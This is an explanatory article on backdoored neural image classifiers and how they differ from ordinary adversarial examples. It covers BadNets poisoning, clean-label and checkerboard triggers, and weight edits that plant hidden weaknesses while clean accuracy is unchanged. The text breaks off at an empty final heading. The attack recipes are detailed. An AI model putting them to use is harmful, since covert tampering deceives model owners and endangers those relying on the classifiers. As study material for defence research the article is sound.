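# Grafted backdoor inputs in neural classifiers: how they are made and how they differ from ordinary adversarial examples

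## Classifiers, adversarial examples and backdoors

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. A neural classifier does this with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are learned from labelled examples. It can be very accurate on everyday inputs and still fail on inputs that somebody has deliberately prepared. Adversarial examples are prepared inputs that exploit flaws left by ordinary training. Backdoor inputs, by contrast, work only because somebody tampered with the classifier or its training beforehand.

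### What a classifier computes

The network receives an image as a list of numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each inner layer of the network computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The resulting values, called activations, form a vector that is a feature representation of the input; most work uses the vector from the last inner layer. The final layer computes one score per class as a weighted sum of the last inner layer's activations. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest probability.

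Training uses a measure of error called the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with each weight, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches of examples. The resulting weights, θ, have a low average loss L(θ, x, y) over images x and their labels y. That average does not include images that are close to x but never occur in the data.

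### Ordinary adversarial examples and how to find one

An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and change the image x. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, state the goal as two conditions on a perturbation δ. The classifier must misclassify x + δ, and the size of δ must not exceed a limit ε. Size can be measured with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value, or the ℓ2 norm, which is Euclidean distance. The most common limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, or eight brightness levels out of 255, which people seldom notice.

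The cheapest gradient attack takes one step. It computes the slope of the loss with respect to every colour value and moves each value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a version with many small steps the standard test. Their projected gradient attack begins at a random point within the limit and repeats

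xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where ∇ₓ L is the slope of the loss with respect to the image, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which pulls any value that has strayed too far back to the edge of the allowed range. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for testing robustness, has as its defaults a limit of 8/255, steps of 2/255 and 100 iterations.

For example, if three of the original image's 3,072 values are 120, 60 and 200, in units of 1/255, their allowed ranges are 112 to 128, 52 to 68 and 192 to 208. After a few steps, the attack might have reached 127, 55 and 200, with slopes of +0.03, −0.001 and −0.4. The attack uses only the signs of the slopes, so it raises the first value by 2 and lowers the other two by 2, which gives 129, 53 and 198. Since 129 is out of range, the projection sets it to 128. The second value moves as far as the third although its slope is 400 times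 smaller. This is deliberate, because the ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately, so the attack does best by changing every value as much as the limit allows. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label replaces y with that label and moves each value against its slope instead.

These attacks work very well on undefended networks. The one-step attack cut the accuracy of one of Mądry and colleagues' handwritten-digit networks from 99.2% to 6.4%, though it was allowed to change each pixel by a generous 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues also ran the projected attack from 100,000 starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better.

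The usual score for a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can check every perturbation, so evaluators run a set of strong attacks and count the images the classifier still gets right. The published figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues examined a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% robust accuracy. The main defence is adversarial training, which attacks each image during training and fits the weights to the attacked version. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used it to reach 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a 20-step attack.

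Defences have improved since then, but slowly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 models on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for such defences. The best CIFAR-10 model reaches 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% accuracy on clean images, compared with 99.5% on clean images for the best undefended classifiers. The top robust accuracy is 44.78% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 62.12% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, under a perturbation limit half as large. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

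### Why ordinary training leaves such points

One family of explanations for adversarial examples is based on the number of dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues studied the region of image space that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled it by starting from random noise and adjusting the noise to raise the network's confidence in that class. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, the region extends substantially in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. By the same measure, natural images of a class vary in about 10. A region that extends in nearly every dimension passes close to almost every point, so a picture of a dog is close to images that the network confidently classifies as "cat". In their simplified model, where the region is an ellipsoid, the expected squared distance to it from a random point drops from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid grows to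 full dimension. Across 18 real networks, higher robust accuracy correlated with lower dimension, but this doesn't establish whether shrinking the regions would by itself make a network robust.

Random noise rarely triggers these errors, even though they lie so close to correctly classified inputs. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and could successfully attack about 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each vulnerable image, up to five times as long as the successful attack. Only 2.57% of those images changed class under any of these perturbations.

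Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explain the gap with a formula. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each value of the image, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. The nearest error then lies at distance

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

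where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image, however, lies 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.54 away from the original. So an error rate of 1% on noise of length 5.54 already implies an error more than twenty times closer. Noise spreads its length over thousands of directions, and very little of it points at the boundary. The distances that Ford and colleagues measured in real networks came close to the formula, and they concluded that adversarial examples need no strange boundary to explain them: a classifier that makes some mistakes in noise must have mistakes nearby.

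The flat boundary is only an approximation. If the boundary were flat, it would be about eleven standard deviations away for noise five times the length of the attack, and practically none of Sutton and colleagues' images should have changed class. Either real boundaries bend towards the image in places or their attack missed some nearer errors. The two groups also differ on whether training on noisy images helps. Ford and colleagues found that it pushed the nearest error further away on average, whereas Sutton and colleagues found that it hardly reduced the share of vulnerable images and lowered accuracy considerably.

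Geometry explains why errors are close but explains little about what the perturbation changes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that it often changes something informative. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, f is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, meaning that it helps predict the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an adversary has picked the worst allowed perturbation of each image. A feature can be useful without being robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards only prediction, so a network will use these fragile features along with the robust ones.

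In "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", Ilyas et al. (2019) chose a new class for each CIFAR-10 training image, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with dogs marked "cat" and ships marked "frog". A fresh network trained on it nevertheless scored 63.3% on the ordinary, correctly labelled test set when the new classes were random, where guessing gives 10%. When each original class always received the same wrong label, the score was 43.7%. Everything a person can see in that second set of images points to the wrong answer, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes. This would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both have learned the same fragile features from the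 same kind of data.

Ilyas and colleagues allow that adversarial examples can have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes one such group, "adversarial bugs", which use no predictive feature and exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights.

### Backdoor inputs

All these explanations concern classifiers that nobody has tampered with. A backdoor input, by contrast, is one that the classifier gets wrong because someone deliberately altered the classifier or its training. Usually the attacker has a trigger, a pattern or change that turns a clean input into a backdoor input, and a target class, the wrong label that the trigger should produce. In the textbook case, an attacker trains a road-sign classifier to misread any stop sign with a certain sticker on it. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes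 such attacks as embedding an exploit during training that a trigger later invokes, and contrasts them with evasion attacks, which act only once the classifier is in use.

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) formally defines a backdoor as a set of inputs T together with a wrong label for each. A backdoored model is correct outside T and reliably wrong on T. Being correct outside T matters as much as being wrong on it, because an owner who tests the model only on clean data won't notice the backdoor.

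Because the definition is based on cause, an input's appearance does not determine whether it is a backdoor input or an ordinary adversarial example. *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection* (2020) uses test networks whose triggers include a white box, a square whose position varies, a photographic filter over the whole picture, and a perturbation too faint to see. The last could pass for an ordinary adversarial example, but it is one only if the same change would have fooled the classifier had nobody tampered with it.

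"Grafted" is a descriptive word here, not an established term. Researchers mostly use the terms backdoored or trojaned models, triggered inputs, and planted or implanted backdoors. *GRAFT* (2026) is the name of a specific attack on networks that analyse hardware designs as graphs.

### Two meanings of "natural"

Here, a naturally occurring adversarial example, as opposed to a grafted one, is one that exists in a classifier without any tampering. The weakness arose by itself, but somebody still has to search for the perturbation that exploits it. The word "natural" also has another use, which is not the one meant here.

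In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues use "natural adversarial example" in a second sense, for unmodified photographs that classifiers get wrong. They downloaded large numbers of pictures, removed those that a standard network classified correctly, and picked clear ones by hand from the rest. They kept 80 of 81,413 dragonfly photographs. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 images. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, classifies about 2% of them correctly, while people classify about 90% correctly. Many of the errors come from misleading backgrounds or textures. Because the images are not perturbed, results on ImageNet-A are weak evidence about robustness to gradient attacks. *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) uses the term in a third, rarer sense, for a misclassified photograph that would be classified correctly after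 an imperceptible change.

### What an attacker may control

An attacker may have a hand in any of five things:

- The training data. Goldblum and colleagues point out that outsiders can leave doctored images on the web for collectors to scrape, or send them straight to whoever compiles the dataset. In federated learning, where many devices jointly train one model, each participant also controls the labels and the updates that its device sends.
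- The weights. A supplier who trains the network for a customer can change them, and so can anyone able to edit the finished file.
- The architecture. Whoever writes the model's code can add operations that respond to a trigger.
- The randomness. Training draws random numbers, for instance for the initial weights and the order of the examples, and a dishonest trainer can choose them instead.
- The input, at the moment of use.

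To make an ordinary adversarial example, an attacker needs control of only the input, plus some knowledge to guide the search. This can come from the weights, which let the attacker compute gradients, or from a similar network whose adversarial examples also fool the target. A backdoor also requires control of one of the other four. The attacker may then not need to search at all during the attack, because one fixed trigger can work on every image. However, untampered classifiers also have universal perturbations, which are single changes that cause errors on most inputs.

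### Measuring attacks and detectors

Clean accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that a backdoored classifier gets right, and attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that it assigns to the target class. An attacker wants both to be high. In *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection*, a road-sign classifier has 96.51% clean accuracy and a 97.40% attack success rate with the white-box trigger, and 94.70% and 90.26% with the photographic filter as trigger. Both numbers are needed to judge a backdoor, since a model that labels every input "stop" has a perfect attack success rate for that class.

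Detectors need another measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Most detectors give each input a suspicion score, and AUROC is the chance that a random bad input scores higher than a random clean one. Suppose three bad inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.3. The bad input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

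A detector with a high AUROC can still be tiresome to use, because AUROC doesn't account for how rare attacks are. If one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, a detector that catches 95% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones will raise about a hundred false alarms for every attack it catches.

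## A stop sign with a sticker: backdoors learned from poisoned training data

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the stop sign attack in *BadNets* (2019), with outsourced training in mind. A customer sends a network design and training images to a contractor, who returns the weights. The customer tests the network on images the contractor has never seen and rejects it if the accuracy is too low. The contractor can do anything during training but can't change the design. A contractor who could change it could easily add a second network that detects the trigger and then overrides the first. Gu and colleagues asked whether one ordinary network could do both jobs with the right weights.

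They poisoned the training data by copying some of the images, stamping a trigger on the copies, giving them a wrong label and adding them to the training set.

### A bright pixel on handwritten digits

The first experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The untampered network classified 99.5% of them correctly. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and another was a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. That corner is dark in every clean image, so no clean digit could set off the backdoor.

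Gu and colleagues tried two ways of relabelling. In the simpler one, they gave triggered copies of one digit the label of another, and tested all 90 pairs with the single-pixel trigger. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and for every pair the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of the triggered images. In the second, they gave each triggered digit the label of the next digit, so that a 3 became a 4. This is harder to learn, because the network has to recognise the digit correctly to give the attacker's label. The attack still succeeded 99.4% of the time, and the clean error rate was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the untampered network.

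Poisoning 10% of the training images was enough to implant the backdoor. Higher rates made the trigger more reliable but increased the errors on clean images. In the first layer of the backdoored networks, Gu and colleagues found filters that appeared dedicated to recognising the trigger. A filter is a small block of weights that the network slides across the image.

### Traffic signs and a Post-it note

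The second target was a network that finds traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. It was trained on 8,612 images of US signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and pasted near the bottom of the sign. Gu and colleagues scaled the trigger to the size of the sign in each photograph and relabelled the triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They give no poisoning rate for this experiment.

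| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues considered the overall clean accuracy close enough to the untampered network's to pass a customer's test. But accuracy on speed-limit signs fell more than the average, by between 3.6 and 12 points. A customer who checked each class separately might have noticed that something was wrong without learning what it was.

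They also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They tested only one sign, but the result shows that a trigger software added to the training images can also work as a physical object.

In another version, triggered signs of every kind received a random wrong label. The backdoored network classified only 1.3% of signs with a yellow square correctly. The untampered network classified 82.0% of signs with the square correctly, and 90.0% of clean signs. The square alone therefore lowers accuracy somewhat, perhaps because it covers part of the sign, but the tampering accounts for nearly all of the drop.

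### What survives retraining

Developers often reuse a trained network by retraining only its last layers for a new task, which is called transfer learning. Gu and colleagues did this with a backdoored network for US traffic signs, using clean photographs of Swedish signs in five classes. They kept the convolutional layers, which extract visual features, and trained new final layers.

The resulting network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A network without the backdoor, retrained in the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor therefore persisted in a weaker form. The trigger caused extra mistakes, but the attacker could no longer choose which wrong label the network gave, because the Swedish network had new classes and new final layers.

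The part of the network that detects the trigger survived retraining. In the last convolutional layer of the US network, three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and they still responded to it in the Swedish network. An attacker can strengthen the backdoor by multiplying the input weights of those neurons before handing over the US network. With a factor of 20, accuracy on triggered Swedish signs fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below the backdoor-free network, and accuracy on clean signs fell to 68.3%. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract comes from this strengthened attack, not from retraining alone.

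### Why training learns the trigger

Training on a poisoned set minimises a sum of two terms, which Abad, Tajalli and colleagues write out in *SoK* (2023). In the notation used earlier, it is

Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σⱼ L(θ, T(xⱼ), t)

The first sum runs over the clean examples, with their correct labels yᵢ. The second runs over the poisoned ones, where T stamps the trigger on image xⱼ and t is the target class. The second sum is there as soon as the poisoned images are in the data, so the person who runs the training doesn't have to add it or know about it.

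Suppose a network is training on 50,000 clean and 500 poisoned examples with cross-entropy loss, and has already learned the clean task fairly well. It gives the correct label of a typical clean image a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.1. It gives the target class of a poisoned image a probability of only 0.01, for a loss of 4.6. The clean images then contribute about 5,000 to the total loss and the poisoned images 2,300, so 1% of the examples account for almost a third of the loss. Gradient descent also pushes up the score of the labelled class more strongly for a poisoned image, because the push is proportional to one minus the class's probability, which is 0.99 for a poisoned image and 0.1 for a clean one.

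The network can lower the second term much more easily by associating the trigger with the target class than by memorising the 500 images one by one, because the association lowers the loss on all of them at once. It barely raises the first term, since clean images don't contain the trigger. The trigger predicts the label on every poisoned image, and ordinary training favours whatever predicts the label, as Ilyas and colleagues argued about fragile features.

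An attacker has a lot of freedom in choosing a trigger. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) shows theoretically that a random direction will usually work as a trigger for linear classifiers with more weights than they need to fit their data. Intuitively, the clean data leave many directions almost unused, so the weights can change along them with little effect on clean inputs.

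### Poisoned images with correct labels

A BadNets attack can work when far less than 10% of the training data is poisoned. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10 with a small black-and-white pattern in one corner, and 75 poisoned images out of 50,000 were enough. The attack's weakness is that the poisoned images are visibly mislabelled. Anyone who sees a truck labelled "bird" will notice the error, and even a crude filter can flag such images for a person to check.

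An attacker can keep every label correct by stamping the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. This clean-label attack mostly fails with a corner pattern. When Turner and colleagues poisoned 1,250 images this way, a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes. A bird labelled "bird" is easy to classify from its beak and feathers, so the network can reach a low loss without the trigger, and training does little to make the network rely on it.

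They made the birds hard to recognise. Before stamping the trigger on each chosen image, they used a projected gradient attack against a separate network they had already trained to move the image away from its correct label, "bird". They limited the change to ε = 300 in the ℓ2 norm, with colour values from 0 to 255, which is about 5.4 levels per value if spread evenly over all 3,072 values. A person still sees a bird, but many of the features a network detects now suggest another class. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so this also holds for the victim's network. During its training, the trigger is therefore a better predictor of the label "bird" in these images than the bird features are.

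With this change, 75 correctly labelled images, or 1.5% of the target class, gave an attack success rate above 50% for half of the classes. Stamping the trigger on unmodified images was ineffective with fewer than 300 images. Clean accuracy dropped visibly only when Turner and colleagues poisoned every image in the target class, because the network then relied on the trigger so completely that it failed to recognise clean images of that class. An earlier version, *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, by Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, reports more than 70% success for the "airplane" class with the same number of images but larger perturbations. Those perturbations occasionally made the label look wrong, which a clean-label attack is meant to avoid.

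A further experiment by Turner and colleagues supports this explanation. Throughout training, they measured the network's loss on the poisoned images with the trigger removed. This loss stayed high, while the loss on the same images with the trigger was as low as on clean images or lower. So the network was relying on the trigger to classify these images.

In the other experiment, Turner and colleagues tested what kind of difficulty the attack needs by adding random noise to the images instead of an adversarial perturbation. A little noise helped the attack, but a lot made it fail. Heavy noise removes the evidence for every class, so a network can classify such an image with only a weak link between trigger and target, too weak to work when the attacker later puts the trigger on a clear photograph of a ship. An adversarial perturbation adds evidence for a wrong class, so the network has to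 learn that the trigger outweighs contrary evidence, which is what the attacker needs at test time.

This attack uses ordinary adversarial examples to plant a backdoor. The attacker adds the adversarial perturbation to the training images, and at test time adds only the trigger.

Many developers randomly flip and crop their training images, which can move or cut off a pattern in one corner. This made the one-corner trigger almost useless, but repeating the pattern in all four corners solved the problem. A fainter trigger also needed more poisoned images, failing with 75 but working with 300. The attacker can then use the full-strength pattern at test time, which raised the success rate to nearly 100% wherever the faint version had exceeded 20%.

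### A stronger trigger with fewer poisoned images

Later work shows that the images don't have to be hard to recognise if the trigger is easy enough to learn. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, make no attempt to hide what the poisoned images show. They looked for a faint pattern that would stand out as much as possible from the normal variation between photographs. If Σ is the covariance matrix of natural images, which describes how their colour values vary together, the pattern δ should maximise

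δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

with every entry between −1 and 1. This favours directions in which natural images hardly vary. Estimating Σ would take data, so Yang and colleagues replaced it with the assumption that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. They also required the same change in all three colour channels. The main part of the score then becomes a sum of (gᵢ − gⱼ)² over all pairs of horizontal and vertical neighbours, where gᵢ is the pattern's value at pixel i. No pair can contribute more than 4, which happens when one pixel is +1 and the other −1. A checkerboard of single pixels achieves this for every pair at once, so it is the best pattern under these assumptions. The attacker makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and darker, and needs no data or trial network to design the trigger.

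The derivation doesn't prove that a network will learn this pattern, so the evidence has to come from experiments. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues poisoned 20 correctly labelled images, 0.04% of the training set, changing each value by at most 10/255. The attack success rate was 95.72%, with a clean accuracy of 94.55%. With a single poisoned image, the success rate was 74.41%. Networks trained on clean data assigned at most 5.20% of checkerboard images to the target class, so the response was learned from the poisoned data and the pattern isn't a universal perturbation that would have worked anyway.

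With the same 20 images and the same limit on the perturbation, Turner and colleagues' attack reached only 0.57%. They had already found that faint triggers fail even with 75 images, so this result is weak evidence of how their attack performs with the larger budget it was designed for.

The checkerboard's effectiveness varies with the network and the dataset. On ViT-Small, a newer type of network called a vision transformer, 20 poisoned images gave only 35.77% success, and 100 gave 53.58%. For a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, Yang and colleagues needed 520 poisoned images and a perturbation of 16/255 to reach 83.76%. Those images made up 0.4% of the training data but 40% of the target class. In a clean-label attack, all the poison has to go into one class, so the share of that class is often the more informative figure.

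### Blended, warped and image-specific triggers

*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) divides triggers into static and dynamic types. It divides static triggers into local patches, patterns that cover the whole image, and sets of triggers that all lead to the same target class. If a defender finds only one trigger in such a set, the others still work.

A single formula, given by Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, covers patches and whole-image patterns:

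poisoned image = (1 − α) · original + α · trigger

where α can differ from pixel to pixel. For a sticker, α is 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. A blended trigger uses a small α over the whole picture. With α = 0.1, an original value of 200 and a trigger value of 40 give 184, so the trigger looks like a faint ghost image. One well-known version blends in a picture of Hello Kitty.

The WaNet attack uses a slight warp of the image as its trigger instead of an added pattern. It shifts the pixels along a smooth field of displacements, as if the picture were printed on rubber and stretched a little. According to Abad and colleagues, 10% of the training images are warped and given the target label, while another 20% are warped with added noise and keep their correct labels. The second group discourages the network from reacting to other warps.

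SSBA, another attack that Abad and colleagues tested, makes a different trigger for each image. A trained network encodes a short string, chosen by the attacker, as a faint perturbation that depends on the image. A defender who compared many triggered images wouldn't find one fixed pattern in all of them.

Such triggers are hard to see in the image, but the backdoor can still be conspicuous in the weights. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, examined 12 attacks and 17 defences. Attacks with invisible triggers still left a few neurons strongly linked to the backdoor, and defences that prune or adjust the weights could often disable them. Xu and colleagues suspect that a fainter trigger needs more influential features inside the network. Their own attack, Grond, repeatedly prunes the most suspicious neurons during training, which spreads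 the backdoor over many others. It withstood the defences better than the 12 earlier attacks, but it requires control of the training, so an attacker who can only add images to someone else's dataset can't use it.

### Size, position and poisoning rate

Researchers usually test a new trigger with their own choice of network, data and settings, which makes results hard to compare. Abad and colleagues trained more than 11,000 backdoored networks to separate the effects of these choices. For the BadNets attack, they varied the size, position and colour of a square trigger, with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 2%. The square's sides were 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width and height.

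They concluded that trigger size matters more than poisoning rate. At a 1% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, for example, enlarging a black square from 6% to 8% raised the success rate on a ResNet (a common type of image network) from 40% to more than 90%. The comparison of size and rate is reasonably fair, since the square's area and the poisoning rate both vary by a factor of four. Raising the poisoning rate generally helped too, but it reduced clean accuracy, usually by less than one point.

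The best position for a trigger depended on the dataset. Small triggers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 worked better in the corners than in the middle, where they compete with the main object. On TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, triggers worked in the middle but mostly failed in the corners. The effect of a trigger's colour also depended on the images. For example, a black square in the corner of an MNIST image is invisible against the black background.

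These results apply to transfer learning, because Abad and colleagues froze most of each network and trained mainly the last layer. A frozen layer can't develop new filters for a trigger, so the trigger has to be large enough for the existing filters to detect. This probably explains part of why size mattered, and why a single pixel was enough for Gu and colleagues, who retrained their digit network on the poisoned data. AlexNet, one of the networks in the study, hardly learned the backdoor until Abad and colleagues unfroze more of its layers.

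A backdoor can also fail if its trigger moves after training. Li and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a 3-by-3 trigger in one fixed place, then moved it by two or three pixels in the test images. The success rate fell from 100% to below 50%. Making the trigger darker also lowered the success rate, but making it brighter did not. This sensitivity is a serious problem for a physical attack, because a camera sees a sticker from varying distances and angles. To reduce it, Li and colleagues applied random flips, shifts and similar changes to the poisoned images during training, so that the network learned the trigger in many positions. In the traffic-sign photographs used by Gu and colleagues, the signs and their stickers already appeared at many sizes and places, which may be why the attack worked with a real Post-it note.

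### Poisoning of classifiers in use

All the backdoors described so far were planted by researchers in their own networks. Attackers have also tried to poison classifiers in public use, but the best-documented cases involve no trigger. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who worked at Google, reported that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's spam filter by marking huge amounts of spam as "not spam", hoping that the filter would learn from these false labels. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say whether any succeeded.

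The other case concerns VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists it as data poisoning and credits McAfee's researchers with the finding. Someone had used a code-rewriting tool to turn one ransomware file into many variants. Some of the variants couldn't run but were still classified as members of the same ransomware family, so any malware classifier trained on those files and labels would have learned from bad examples.

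Both cases show that outsiders can get bad examples into the training data of a working classifier, which is the first step of a BadNets attack. But the spammers wanted the filter to let through spam in general, not only messages with a secret mark.

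## Editing the weights of a finished classifier to plant a weakness

An attacker who can edit a finished network's weights can plant a weakness without poisoning the training data. The attacker could be a dishonest employee, or anyone who downloads a public model, changes it and uploads it again.

Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, showed how little it can take to plant a weakness. They reversed the usual robustness problem by asking whether one can start with a robust classifier and construct a second that performs the same on natural images but fails under imperceptible changes.

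### Tilting a linear classifier

The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes. It multiplies an image x by a weight vector w and chooses the class by the sign of the result, w · x. Suppose there is a direction u, of length 1, in which the data do not vary, so that u · x = 0 for every clean image. The attacker replaces w with

w′ = w + k u

where k is a number of the attacker's choice. For every clean image,

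w′ · x = w · x + k (u · x) = w · x

so the outputs stay exactly the same however large k is, and no test on clean images can reveal the change. The boundary between the classes has tilted, however. To see the effect, reflect x in the new boundary:

x̃ = x − 2 (w′ · x / ‖w′‖²) w′

Multiplying both sides by w′ gives w′ · x̃ = −w′ · x, which means that the classifier assigns x̃ to the opposite class just as firmly as it assigned x to the right one. The distance between the two points is

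‖x̃ − x‖ = 2 |w · x| / ‖w′‖

The numerator doesn't depend on k, while the denominator grows with it. The attacker can therefore make the necessary perturbation as small as desired.

In this example, w = (1, 0), u = (0, 1) and the clean input is x = (2, 0). The second coordinate is zero for all clean inputs, and the output for x is 2 for any k. The distance is 4 / √(1 + k²).

| k | New weights w′ | Mirrored point x̃ | Distance from x |
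|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (−2, 0) | 4 |
| 10 | (1, 10) | (1.96, −0.40) | 0.40 |
| 100 | (1, 100) | (2.00, −0.04) | 0.04 |

Without tilting, the attacker has to move the point to (−2, 0), where a real member of the other class might lie. With k = 100, the point hardly moves, and almost entirely in the direction in which clean data never vary. Reaching the boundary takes half the distance in each case.

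Tanay and colleagues tried this on a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST dataset. To choose u, they used principal component analysis, which ranks the directions in a dataset by how much the data vary along them, and took the lowest-ranked direction. The outermost pixels in MNIST are always black, so there are directions along which the data don't vary at all. Five versions of the classifier, with k between 0 and 100, all had an error rate of 2.0% on the test set, but the perturbation needed to turn a 3 into a 7 shrank steadily as k grew.

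### From one boundary to a whole network

A network with several layers has no single boundary to tilt, so Tanay and colleagues used a simple alternative for MNIST. They added one unit to each hidden layer that only passed on the value p of the top left pixel. At the output, they added kp to the score for the digit 0. That pixel is black in every clean image, so p is zero and the scores don't change. If the score for 7 exceeds the score for 0 by 5 points and k is 1,000, a pixel value just above 0.005, little more than one brightness level out of 255, is enough to reverse the decision.

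This version needs a pixel that is never used, which most datasets don't have, and it changes the design of the network. The general attack avoids both problems by rewriting part of an existing layer. The attacker finds the directions in which the training images vary least and the directions in which the layer's outputs vary most, then changes the weights so that moving an image by ε along a low-variance direction moves the layer's output by kε along a high-variance direction. With k = 40, moving the image by 0.05 moves the layer's output by 2.

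Tanay and colleagues applied this to the first layer of a four-layer network that reads house numbers in street photographs. They linked 32 flat directions to 32 output directions, with k = 40 for the most important one and smaller factors for the rest. The network's accuracy was 92.0% both before and after the change. In a gradient attack on 1,000 test images, the median ℓ2 norm of the perturbation needed fell from 1.5 to 0.067, a factor of 22.

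Some of the adversarial examples for the original network had begun to look like the wrong digit, while those for the altered network showed only a faint, fine-grained pattern. A perturbation of 0.067, spread evenly over all the colour values, changes each by about a third of a brightness level, so saving the picture in an ordinary image file could round much of it away. An attacker who has to submit files would need a somewhat larger perturbation.

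Flat directions in real photographs are only approximately flat, so the term k (u · x) is small but not zero, and it grows with k. Tanay and colleagues found that clean accuracy began to fall when they tilted too strongly or in too many directions.

The tilted network has no secret trigger. Anyone with the weights can find a separate perturbation for each image, using the same gradient attack that finds ordinary adversarial examples. The perturbed images count as backdoor inputs only because somebody planted the weakness.

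The same trick also works as a separate module, so an attacker who can insert the module in front of someone else's classifier doesn't have to change the classifier itself. Tanay and colleagues built one by tilting a layer that simply copies its input. They call it a steganogram decoder, after steganography, the practice of hiding messages in pictures. Natural images pass through almost unchanged. To hide a different picture in an image, the attacker takes the difference between the two along each main direction, divides it by the matching tilting factor, and writes the result into a flat direction. The decoder multiplies that result by the same factor, which restores the difference. With k = 450 and 1,024 tilted directions, the decoded image was indistinguishable from the hidden target.

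### Training a network to respond to a faint signal

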